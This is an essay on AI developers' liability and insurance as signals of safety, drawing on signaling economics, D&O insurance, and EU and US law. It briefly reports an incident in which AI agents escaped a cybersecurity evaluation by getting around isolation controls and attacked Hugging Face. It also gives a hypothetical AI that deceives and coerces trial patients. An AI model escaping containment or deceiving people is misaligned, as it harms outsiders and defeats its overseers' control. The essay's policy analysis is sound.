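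This information had only a limited effect on the price. Underwriters started with a formula based on factors such as a company's market value, industry and share-price volatility, then raised or lowered the result by judgment. One broker thought they could adjust it by as much as 40% in either direction. If the formula gave $1.5 million for both firms in the example, the careful firm would pay at least $0.9 million and the careless one at most $2.1 million. Outsiders could still tell the firms apart by their premiums, but the premiums would differ much less than the risks. The careful firm would pay at least $0.4 million more than its expected claims, and the careless firm at least $0.4 million less than its own.

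Competition made prices even less informative. An underwriter who charged a risky company much more than rivals did would probably lose the business. A broker said that one insurer offered very good deals to difficult clients at the end of the month if it hadn't met its sales target. The insurers' actuaries doubted that underwriters applied standards consistently. The market also goes through cycles, and when insurers have plenty of money to put at risk, they ask fewer questions and cut prices.

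Baker and Griffith conclude that insurers try to charge riskier companies more, though good companies probably still subsidize bad ones to some extent. *Failed Governance* (2018), a comment on their later book about D&O insurance, takes their findings to mean that premiums don't vary with risk. The two readings may differ partly because their 2007 article relied on interviews from just after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when insurers had become stricter. One broker said that insurers' new interest in governance was already fading. The interviews also show what insurers said they did, but price data are a better test of whether it worked.

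Such data exist in Canada, where D&O policy details have been public since 1993. Core (2000) found in *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* that Canadian premiums contained useful information about the quality of companies' governance. Boyer (2012) studied companies that went public in Canada between 1996 and 2006 in *Insurer Information, Insiders and Initial Public Offering*. Companies that paid a higher premium per dollar of cover had lower and more volatile share returns in their first year.

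The link with returns disappeared after the first year. New companies disclose their insurance only after their first annual report, so Boyer thinks investors gradually learned what insurers already knew. The result for returns is stronger evidence that insurers knew more than investors than the result for volatility is, because an insurer could predict volatility from a company's industry and other public facts. If investors had already known why the insurer was worried, the share price should have reflected it.

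### Inspection without supervision

An insurer could also make a firm safer after selling it a policy. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Baker and Griffith explain why economists would expect directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers to do this. Monitoring limits moral hazard, and an insurer's advice should be credible because the insurer pays if the advice is bad. But according to a summary by Insurance Journal (2007), Baker and Griffith found that the insurers neither required nor provided measures to prevent losses. The insurers also let companies choose their own lawyers and run their own defense.

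In *Changing Guards*, Verstein (2022) argues that insurers tolerate bad governance because they expect to recover their losses from the same company in later years. Suppose an insurer pays a $50 million claim and then charges the company an extra $5 million a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, it has lost nothing, so it had little reason to prevent the claim. The higher premium would also reflect the company's past and might reveal little about how careful it is now. Verstein proposes making companies change insurers every few years, which would give each insurer less time to recover its money and therefore more reason to prevent losses.

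A premium for directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance shows, at best, what the insurer thought of a company when it sold the policy. In Texas, the sureties that issued bonds for oil producers may have monitored those producers more closely than D&O insurers monitor the companies they cover.

### Why investors seldom see the price

In the United States, most investors can't see even that. Griffith (2006), in *Uncovering a Gatekeeper*, argues that investors could learn a lot about a company from its D&O premiums, but that companies have no incentive to disclose them and regulators don't require it. He proposed making companies disclose their premiums, limits, retentions and insurer's name. Luo and Krivogorsky (2017), in *The materiality of directors' and officers' insurance information*, were still arguing for regulation. Boyer mentions an earlier study that found premiums for only 27 companies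 incorporated in New York and 12 large companies that disclosed them voluntarily. None of these companies said how much cover the premium had bought.

By Grossman's reasoning, every company except the worst should want to publish its premium. A likely reason they don't is that shareholders' lawyers usually settle for an amount the insurance will cover, so publishing the coverage limit would tell them how much to ask for.

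Investors can't rely on the pricing plans that insurers file with state regulators either. Baker and Griffith found that underwriters did not use these plans to set premiums. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about this kind of insurance, their later book proposes that companies disclose how much of each settlement their insurers paid. This would reveal something about a company's conduct, but only after shareholders had sued.

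Even if companies published their premiums, investors would need to interpret them. Baker and Griffith advise adjusting for size, industry and other financial factors, and comparing only policies sold at about the same time, because prices rise and fall across the whole market. This is feasible with thousands of public companies, but harder in newer markets such as cyber insurance, where pricing has been cruder, or insurance for AI risks, where there are few similar developers to compare.

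## What liability AI developers accept now

Insurance premiums are mostly secret, but many of the terms on which AI developers accept or refuse liability are public. Those terms are informative only where the law lets the developer choose whether to accept liability.

Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing outsiders a $100 million loss, a careless developer has a 5% chance, and being thought careful is worth $3 million a year in extra business. If the law didn't require developers to compensate victims, a promise to pay the full loss would cost the careful developer $1 million a year on average and the careless one $5 million, so only the careful developer would make it.

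Now suppose courts would already make either developer pay half of such a loss. The promise then adds only $2.5 million a year to the careless developer's costs, which is less than it gains by imitating its rival, so both make the promise. If *d* is what the law would make the developer pay for each failure anyway, only the excess over *d* can separate the two:

*q*(*w* − *d*) ≥ *G* > *p*(*w* − *d*)

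Here *w* would have to be at least $110 million, which is more than the harm. If courts always awarded full damages, a developer's statement that it accepts liability for them would add nothing to what it already owed, so the statement would not be a credible signal of quality.

Developers may also be unable to signal safety by promising to pay more than the harm they cause. Daughety and Reinganum (2008), in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, point out that when a product injures someone, liability law overrides any warranty that might have signaled safety. A promise large enough to be a signal would typically exceed the expected harm, so courts may treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

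### How liability changes what a price reveals

If the law fixes who pays for an injury, a seller can still choose the price of its product. Daughety and Reinganum (1995), in *Product Safety*, found that what buyers can learn from that price when they can't see how safe the product is depends on how the law splits the loss between the seller and the injured buyer.

In the working version of the model, Daughety and Reinganum's *Product Safety* (1992), a safer product costs more to make but leads to fewer claims. The seller's full cost per unit is its production cost plus the damages it expects to pay. The careless pump is $300 cheaper to make than the careful one and fails eight percentage points more often, so it saves its maker $3,750 for each extra failure. The careless pump therefore has the higher full cost if the law makes the seller pay more than $3,750 per failure, and the lower full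 cost if the seller pays less.

To see what happens to prices, suppose that only one maker sells pumps to many factories. Nobody would pay $1,500 for even a perfectly safe pump, but each dollar off the price adds one sale. Buyers count any flood damage they expect to bear themselves as part of the price. A flood still causes $5,000 of damage.

| Seller pays per failure | Full cost, careful | Full cost, careless | Price, careful | Price, careless |
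|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $770 | $550 | $1,322 | $825 |
| $3,750 | $825 | $825 | No revealing price | No revealing price |
| $4,500 | $840 | $900 | $1,088 | $1,175 |

When the law makes the seller pay little of the damage, a careful maker signals with a high price, since lost sales again cost a careless maker more. The more expensive pump is then the safer one. This reverses when the seller pays most of the damage, because the careful maker then signals with a low price. It charges $1,088 instead of the $1,165 it would charge if buyers could see its quality, and sells 402 pumps instead of 325. Each extra sale exposes it to another possible claim, a risk that a careless maker can't afford.

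Signaling quality also costs a careful maker much less under the stricter law. The maker earns about 6% less profit than it would if buyers could see quality when it pays $4,500 per failure, and about half as much when it pays $1,000.

Weak liability can make a safe design unattractive to a firm. In Daughety and Reinganum's 1992 version, a firm with little liability may keep doing research because its product is too safe, and therefore too expensive. In their example, the firm might replace a very safe drug made from a rare plant with a cheaper, somewhat riskier synthetic.

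The 2008 paper also lets sellers choose whether to signal safety through price or pay an independent party to verify it. If sellers bear little liability, a careful seller may signal with a high price even when verification would be better for society, so compulsory disclosure can help. Careful sellers who bear substantial liability already signal with low prices and sell more. In the model, disclosure then does harm even if it is free, because it removes their reason to keep prices low.

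In *Everybody Out of the Pool* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1997), sellers could make safety claims as well as set prices, but the claims gave buyers no information beyond the price. Often the price didn't reveal safety either, unless courts could also award punitive damages. Competition reduced the punitive damages needed for prices to reveal safety.

The economic models fit AI developers only loosely, since they assume that the victim is the buyer and, in the 1992 version, that the seller can't go bankrupt. But their point about exposure to liability still applies. If a developer had to pay for most of the harm its AI models caused, releasing one widely would be some evidence of confidence in it. Wide release would be weaker evidence if the developer had to pay for little of the harm, because a careless developer could do the same.

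### The default in the United States

American victims of AI systems mostly rely on state tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. They usually have to show that the developer was negligent or that its product was defective. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was not negligent and did not intend the harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who must pay if the tiger hurts anybody, whatever precautions the owner took.

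Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so it can signal quality by promising to pay anyway. But it is unclear how much liability American law already imposes. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that existing law on ultrahazardous activities can deal with break-ins by AI agents. If courts agreed, every developer would face strict liability for these break-ins, and volunteering to accept it would no longer set a developer apart.

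The break-ins Porcaro refers to happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around controls meant to isolate them. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over the attacks and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

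Instead of suing OpenAI over the hack, Hugging Face's chief executive asked the company for $100 million worth of computing power and the complete records of what its agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A payment negotiated after an accident is a poor signal of care, because a careless company would also pay to avoid a trial. A promise made before the accident would have been better evidence of care.

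Courts have also begun to consider injuries to users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claim over her son's suicide go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company. Kahn's newsletter reported in October 2026 that the company had filed for bankruptcy. A bankrupt company may be unable to pay its victims much, even if it accepts liability.

### The default in the European Union

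The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves developers less choice about which liability they accept. It updates the product liability rules of 1985 and counts software as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. No contract can limit or exclude this liability toward the injured person.

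The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from December 9, 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones. Member states have to pass their own laws to put the directive into effect. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by June only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts.

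An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must sometimes presume the defect or the link. For example, they presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. The presumptions matter for AI because outsiders rarely know how a developer trained or tested a model.

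The directive requires all developers, whatever the quality of their products, to accept liability for the harms it covers. A developer that announces it will compensate European users for these harms is promising only to obey the law. The announcement might still help users who don't know their rights, but it doesn't distinguish the developer from its competitors.

Developers can still signal quality by accepting liability for harms the directive doesn't cover. It compensates only natural persons, for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company whose servers were damaged by an AI agent couldn't claim under it. A developer that promised to pay such companies would therefore be accepting more liability than the directive imposes.

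A developer could also give up a defense. Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this defense in some circumstances. Jones Day reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while the German and Swedish drafts keep it. A developer that promised German users never to rely on the defense would be betting that its models had few undiscovered defects, but the same promise would add nothing under Finland's draft.

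The directive also exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could matter when a model causes harm during testing. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new rules in an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, while a leading center-right member said the existing AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted the new rules to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents.

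### Disclaimers and damage caps

Within these legal limits, developers usually start their contracts by refusing liability. Under its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI supplied its services "as is" and capped damages at $100 or what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone who had paid $20 a month for the whole year, the cap was $240. Software contracts between businesses commonly cap ordinary claims at about a year's fees.

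A customer has to win a claim to collect any money under a cap of this size, and the "as is" clause makes that harder. The cap might look like the full refund that separated careful and careless sellers in the warranty example, but the seller in that example paid automatically when the product failed. The customer's loss could also be far larger than the price, since a wrong answer from a $20 subscription could cost a business thousands of dollars.

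Disclaimers matter most for financial losses and have less effect on claims for injury. Daughety and Reinganum noted in 1997 that disclaimers generally failed to limit liability for injuries in American courts, and the European directive forbids them for the harms it covers.

Careful and careless software companies have both long disclaimed liability, so a disclaimer alone is weak evidence about a developer. It can also have an innocent reason, the division of labor that Priest described for warranties. A developer can't know whether a customer will use a chatbot's answer in a school essay or a bridge design, but the customer can check the answer before using it. This explanation is weaker for an agent that acts on its own, because the customer may not be able to check its actions first. Buyers would have more reason to worry if a developer advertised an agent as safe to leave unsupervised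 but refused to pay for the mistakes it made unsupervised.

### Copyright indemnities

The main exception to these refusals began with copyright claims. Business customers feared that the copyright holders of books or pictures used to train a model would sue them over its output. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend customers of its Copilot assistants against such claims and pay any judgment or settlement. Google made a similar promise in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December.

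In principle, these promises could have been informative. A developer knows much more than its customers about its training data, and an indemnity costs more if that data is likely to provoke lawsuits. A developer with clean data could therefore have made a promise that rivals with riskier data couldn't afford.

Rivals quickly copied Microsoft's promise to indemnify customers, which suggests that they could all afford it. OpenAI made its promise when authors were already suing it over its training data. Copyright owners had good reason to sue developers rather than customers, because developers had copied the works and had more money than most customers. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its own use of pirated books, in a case that involved no customer indemnity. If few people sue customers, an indemnity costs a developer little, whatever the developer's training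 data contains.

Microsoft's terms reduced the cost further by requiring customers to use its content filters and not to try to produce infringing material. This fits Priest's theory, since customers control what they ask for, but it also left the riskiest uses uncovered.

By the end of 2023, copyright indemnities were common enough among large developers that offering one did little to distinguish a developer from its competitors. Under Grossman's reasoning, a business could now learn more from a refusal to offer an indemnity than from an offer, and could reasonably ask why a developer refused. But a refusal would mostly have been evidence about copyright risk, and a developer that owns the rights to all its training data can still build a dangerous model.

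Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 disclosed that some of its indemnities had no cap. An uncapped indemnity is more credible than one limited to a year's fees, because a careless developer stands to lose much more by offering it. The disclosure is also more credible than an advertisement, because American securities law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. But a prospectus is supposed to warn investors about ways the company could lose money, so a cautious lawyer might list an obligation that is unlikely to cost much.

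The value of an uncapped indemnity as evidence also depends on which claims it covers. If it covers copyright claims, it is evidence about training data and the legal risks of a model's output. To be evidence about safeguards, it would have to cover harm such as an agent breaking into a stranger's computers. Customers who negotiate privately may obtain broader promises, but the public can't see those terms and so can't learn from them.

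### Money back if the agent fails

Some sellers of customer-service agents have put their revenue at risk more directly. In 2023, Intercom began charging 99 cents for each conversation its agent Fin resolved and nothing for the rest. Some sellers also offer refunds if the agent misses a promised success rate.

A guarantee of this kind can be an excellent signal. Suppose a store has 10,000 conversations a month, and the seller promises a full refund for any month in which its agent resolves fewer than 60% of them. A good agent resolves 65% on average and a poor one 50%. With so many conversations, luck typically shifts the monthly result by only about half a percentage point, so the seller of the poor agent would pay a refund almost every month and the seller of the good one almost never would.

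The two sides have to agree on what counts as a resolution. If the seller counts customers who give up in frustration as resolved, a bad agent can look good. The guarantee is also weak evidence about rare harms. An agent that reveals someone's private records once in ten million conversations might not do so at this store for decades, and it would still meet the 60% target in the month it did.

### Cars and medical diagnosis

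Companies in other industries have accepted liability for particular decisions their software makes. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo was not yet selling such a car, so the promise created no immediate liability, although breaking it later might have hurt the company's reputation.

When Mercedes-Benz launched its Drive Pilot driving system in Germany in 2022, it said it would accept liability for accidents the system caused while driving. Drivers could take their attention off the road but had to take over when prompted. At first the system worked only on certain motorways at up to 60 kilometers an hour.

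Those limits make the promise weaker evidence of quality, because even a careless manufacturer could afford to accept liability for slow traffic on a few well-mapped roads, where serious accidents are rare. Accepting liability at high speed in heavy rain would be stronger evidence of a good system. Drive Pilot's promise was still more informative than a robotaxi company's payment for its own crashes would be, because without a human driver the company has few others to blame.

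In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized a system from IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them. The company said it accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance. This made the product easier to sell to family doctors, many of whom couldn't have checked the diagnoses themselves.

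IDx could estimate what its promise would cost because it had tested the system in a trial with 900 patients. But the regulator had reviewed the same evidence, so doctors already had some assurance of quality. The promise mainly added a commitment to pay if the system performed worse in ordinary clinics than in the trial.

Both companies accepted liability for a narrow task, in conditions they had chosen, for decisions the customer was not expected to check. A general-purpose AI model is not limited in these ways, and its developer can't easily estimate how often it will cause harm across all its uses. A developer could still accept liability for a single use in which it had measured the failure rate, such as an agent that processes refunds up to a fixed amount.

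### What developers say about liability law

Developers' support for or opposition to liability laws is only limited evidence of how careful they are. In the opening example, a law that made developers pay for all the harm they caused would cost the careless developer $5 million a year and the careful one $1 million. If a public endorsement raised the chance of such a law by two percentage points, endorsing it would cost the careless developer an average of $100,000 a year and the careful one $20,000. Both would endorse the law in order to be thought careful, which is worth $3 million.

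A law also binds competitors. In Daughety and Reinganum's 1992 version, a firm facing substantial liability would want a minimum safety standard even before it knew how safe its own product would be. When dangerous products are possible, makers of safer ones have to cut their prices further to show that their products are safe, and a standard lets them cut less. A company's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it is unusually safe.

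This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's recent positions. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the company asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc cites. By then the company had a damaged reputation to repair. In 2024 it had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

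Anthropic (2026) wrote in a June policy framework that obeying a federal safety law should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. It also wrote that federal law should not override people's right to bring claims under state statutes or common law. If Congress followed this advice, a developer that had passed every required test could still have to pay when its model hurt someone.

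Four months later Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

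Anthropic's draft may not have contradicted the framework on liability, because the state laws in Stanciuc's account cover what developers must report and who checks them, not whether victims can sue. The framework had also allowed federal law to replace state rules on testing and reporting, but only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed. Critics called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. The draft did not require evaluators to have a license. It let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

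In one respect, a confidential draft is better evidence than a published framework, because Anthropic didn't write it to impress the public. But it may show what the company thought Congress would pass rather than what it most wanted.

Developers can accept more liability without a new law. OpenAI could apply Altman's idea to itself by promising to compensate anyone its models attack on their own initiative. Unlike an endorsement, that promise would cost OpenAI more if it expected more attacks, and it would bind OpenAI even if its competitors promised nothing. Kahn warns that strict liability for the whole industry could hold back open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A promise by one company would avoid the first problem because it would impose nothing on open-source developers.

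## Harms larger than the developer's assets, and harms to strangers

A developer that accepts liability for everything its models do still can't lose more than it owns. Its customers may also see no reason to pay extra for a promise that protects other people. Both problems are worst for very large accidents, so a liability promise provides the weakest evidence about the harms the public has most reason to fear.

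### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how people and firms behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000. Such a person may take up an activity that does more harm than good, and may take too little care over it. Shavell's example of a firm is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The small Texas oil producers that left wells unplugged were in a similar position.

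Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the total cost to someone who is liable for any harm as

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*)

Here *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of harm at that level of care, and min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the person's assets and the harm. A person with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm would pay $1,000 on average, although the expected harm is $10,000.

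The same ceiling applies to a promise. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage to outsiders, and a careless one has a 1% chance. Being thought careful is worth $5 billion a year, and the law wouldn't otherwise make either of them pay. If *D* is the damage and *A* is a developer's assets, a promise to pay for all the damage costs the careless developer more than the careful one by

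(*q* − *p*) × min(*D*, *A*)

| | Cost to the careful developer | Cost to the careless developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both could pay $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Each has $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |

If both developers could pay in full, only the careful one would make the promise. But if each has only $100 billion, the careless developer gives up $1 billion on average to gain $5 billion, so both make the promise and the public learns nothing from it. A larger promise wouldn't help, because a developer with $100 billion can't lose more than that, even if it promises $10 trillion. The promise distinguishes the careful developer from the careless one only if each has at least $500 billion to lose.

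Because of existing law, promising to pay for all the damage can cost a developer nothing. If courts would already make it pay a tenth of $1 trillion in damage, that $100 billion would take everything it had, so it would have no money left to lose by promising to pay the rest.

These figures are close to a real developer's finances. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. After a catastrophe, victims might therefore have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers for the money. Companies can also arrange to have less to lose, for example by operating through a thinly funded subsidiary or by borrowing from secured lenders, who are paid before accident victims in a bankruptcy. A subsidiary's promise therefore means more if its parent company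 guarantees it.

A company's owners can lose more than its present assets, because bankruptcy also deprives them of its future profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the threat of this loss makes some firms take more care than a fully solvent firm would. But in the model, firms whose main danger is failing for lack of profit take less care than their assets alone would predict. The threat of losing future profits also does little to make a promise to pay for harm informative, because a developer whose model had caused $1 trillion of damage would probably lose its business whether or not it had made the promise.

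A promise to pay if its AI kills everyone costs a developer nothing, however likely that outcome is, because nobody would be left to collect. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. If he is right, promises of compensation can distinguish careful developers from careless ones only on the smaller part of the risk, which comes from harms that could be compensated.

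### When accepting liability weakens care

When a harm could exceed a developer's assets, a promise to pay regardless of fault could make the developer less careful. A developer liable only for negligence can protect all its assets by taking reasonable care, but if it must pay regardless of fault, care only makes bankruptcy less likely.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns below show what each program would cost in total.

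| Safety program | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Price plus expected harm | Price plus expected payment, if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but a developer that must always pay does best with the basic one. Suppose courts apply a negligence rule and regard the advanced program as reasonable care. A developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing, which is less than the $60 million cost of the basic program. If this developer promised to pay whether or not it was negligent, it would have a reason to go back to the basic program.

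Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program too, but with these figures the incentive is too weak. If courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy. In practice courts also make mistakes, so even a careful developer couldn't count on owing nothing.

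### Harm to people who are not customers

In most of the earlier examples, sellers profited from a signal because buyers would pay more for a product less likely to hurt them. Buyers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

In the last section, a careful developer promised to pay for a $100 million loss, at an average cost of $1 million a year, because being thought careful brought in $3 million of extra business. If the losses fall entirely on strangers and customers don't care about those losses, the promise brings in no extra business. Neither developer then makes it, so no one can learn anything about either developer from the lack of a promise. Grossman's buyers could assume the worst about a seller that offered no warranty only because a good seller would have gained by offering one.

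Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, uses two American safety bodies to show how harms to customers differ from harms to strangers. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their electrical products. Weil thinks this works despite the apparent conflict of interest, because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want honest tests. Car buyers have less reason to care about pedestrians. But car insurers pay when their customers injure someone, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting people. Weil thinks much of the danger from advanced AI is also to strangers, since a rogue model might attack a company that is neither its developer nor its user.

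Ordinary contracts can't solve the problem. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that developers and users can agree on who bears a loss, but strangers are not party to the agreement. Business customers may still care about harm to strangers to the extent that those strangers could sue them. A bank that deploys an AI agent would value the developer's promise to cover claims from people the agent harms, but it has no such reason to value a promise about models it doesn't use.

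A promise to strangers therefore needs another audience, such as regulators, who could reward it with faster approvals or fewer inspections. The reward would have to be small enough that careless developers wouldn't make the promise too. Protection from lawsuits would defeat the purpose. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded developers from liability if they met an accredited private body's standards.

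Investors want to know which developer is careful, because an accident could make their shares worthless. But they also bear the cost of any payment to strangers, and they can lose only what they invested, however many people an accident hurts. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company didn't expect investors to reward spending on safety. In his view, the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it.

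Employees might be a better audience for these signals. Some would work for less, or refuse to leave for a rival, if they believed their employer was careful, which matters to the developer because AI researchers are expensive to replace. Employees can also see some of what happens inside the company, so they depend less on promises than the public does.

Voters are the largest group at risk, but they can reward a developer only indirectly, through the laws they support. They may also judge the industry as a whole. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage every leading developer, whichever one caused it. The public could also credit the whole industry for one company's promise, and careless rivals would then benefit without making a similar promise.

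### Causes that victims cannot prove

A promise to pay for harm costs a developer nothing when victims can't show who caused the harm. In the $100 million example, the promise cost the careless developer $5 million a year on average, and being thought careful was worth $3 million. If victims could prove who caused the harm less than 60% of the time, the promise would cost the careless developer less than $3 million, and it would profit from making the same promise as a careful one.

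Victims may also find it harder to prove their case against the careless developer. Suppose the careful developer keeps complete records of what its models do, so victims can prove their case 90% of the time, while the careless one keeps few and victims succeed 15% of the time. The promise then costs the careful developer $900,000 a year and the careless one only $750,000, even though the careless one causes five times as much harm. A promise to preserve records and hand them over would help to prevent this, as would a rule that presumes fault when records are missing, like the presumption in the European directive.

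Weil and Arnold are fairly optimistic about proving causation. They compare AI liability with a carbon price, and note that nobody can trace a particular flood to one company's emissions, whereas it should generally be feasible to trace AI harms to particular systems. That seems right for an agent that breaks into computers from its developer's own servers. It is less convincing for a terrorist who gets advice from several chatbots and a textbook, or for a model that anyone can download and run without leaving records with the developer.

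People who agree on what happened may still disagree about whether the promise covers it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes, and a developer's own promise would lead to similar disputes. A developer that promised to pay for attacks its models made "on their own initiative" could argue that a user's badly worded instructions had started the attack.

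### Developers who underrate their own risk

Like a manufacturer that doesn't know about a design flaw, a developer that wrongly believes it is careful will promise as readily as one that is. Suppose the careless developer in the trillion-dollar example could pay in full but thought its chance of causing the damage was 0.1% when it was really 1%. It would expect the promise to cost $1 billion, a tenth of the true figure, and would make it to gain $5 billion. A careful developer that overestimated its risk might refuse. Whether a developer made the promise would then show how confident it was rather than how careful it was.

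Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A developer that sees little danger spends less time on precautions and can release its models sooner.

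Psychological research makes such mistakes plausible. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and optimists may know the average risk but think their own is lower. Most of these studies concern consumers, though research on managers finds similar biases. Older firms tend to handle rare disasters better in industries where disasters have already happened, which gives little reassurance about a young industry.

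Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A plaintiff could use worrying test results as evidence, so a developer may prefer not to run the test and to go on believing that its model is safe. He considers this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover these risks, and he concludes that the law also needs safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

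An insurer could correct for overconfidence, because it bases its price on its own estimate of the risk. The developer that thought its promise would cost $1 billion would be charged a premium of $10 billion if the insurer estimated the risk more accurately, and would probably refuse to pay it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that overconfident people tend to go without insurance while anxious people buy it, although nobody knows whether firms behave the same way. If they do, a developer that promises to pay but declines to insure the promise may be overconfident.

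### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. When a smaller accident reveals that such a catastrophe could have happened, courts would order the developer to pay punitive damages, which are sums awarded on top of compensation for the victim's losses.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they become ill. The patients can sue for their injuries. But the system has also shown that it will pursue a goal by means its developer never intended, and a more capable system with that tendency could have done far more damage. Weil proposes that each patient should receive punitive damages of

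*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. *C*ₚ/*C*ₜ is the patient's share of all the harm that courts can compensate. The last term measures how closely the patient's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

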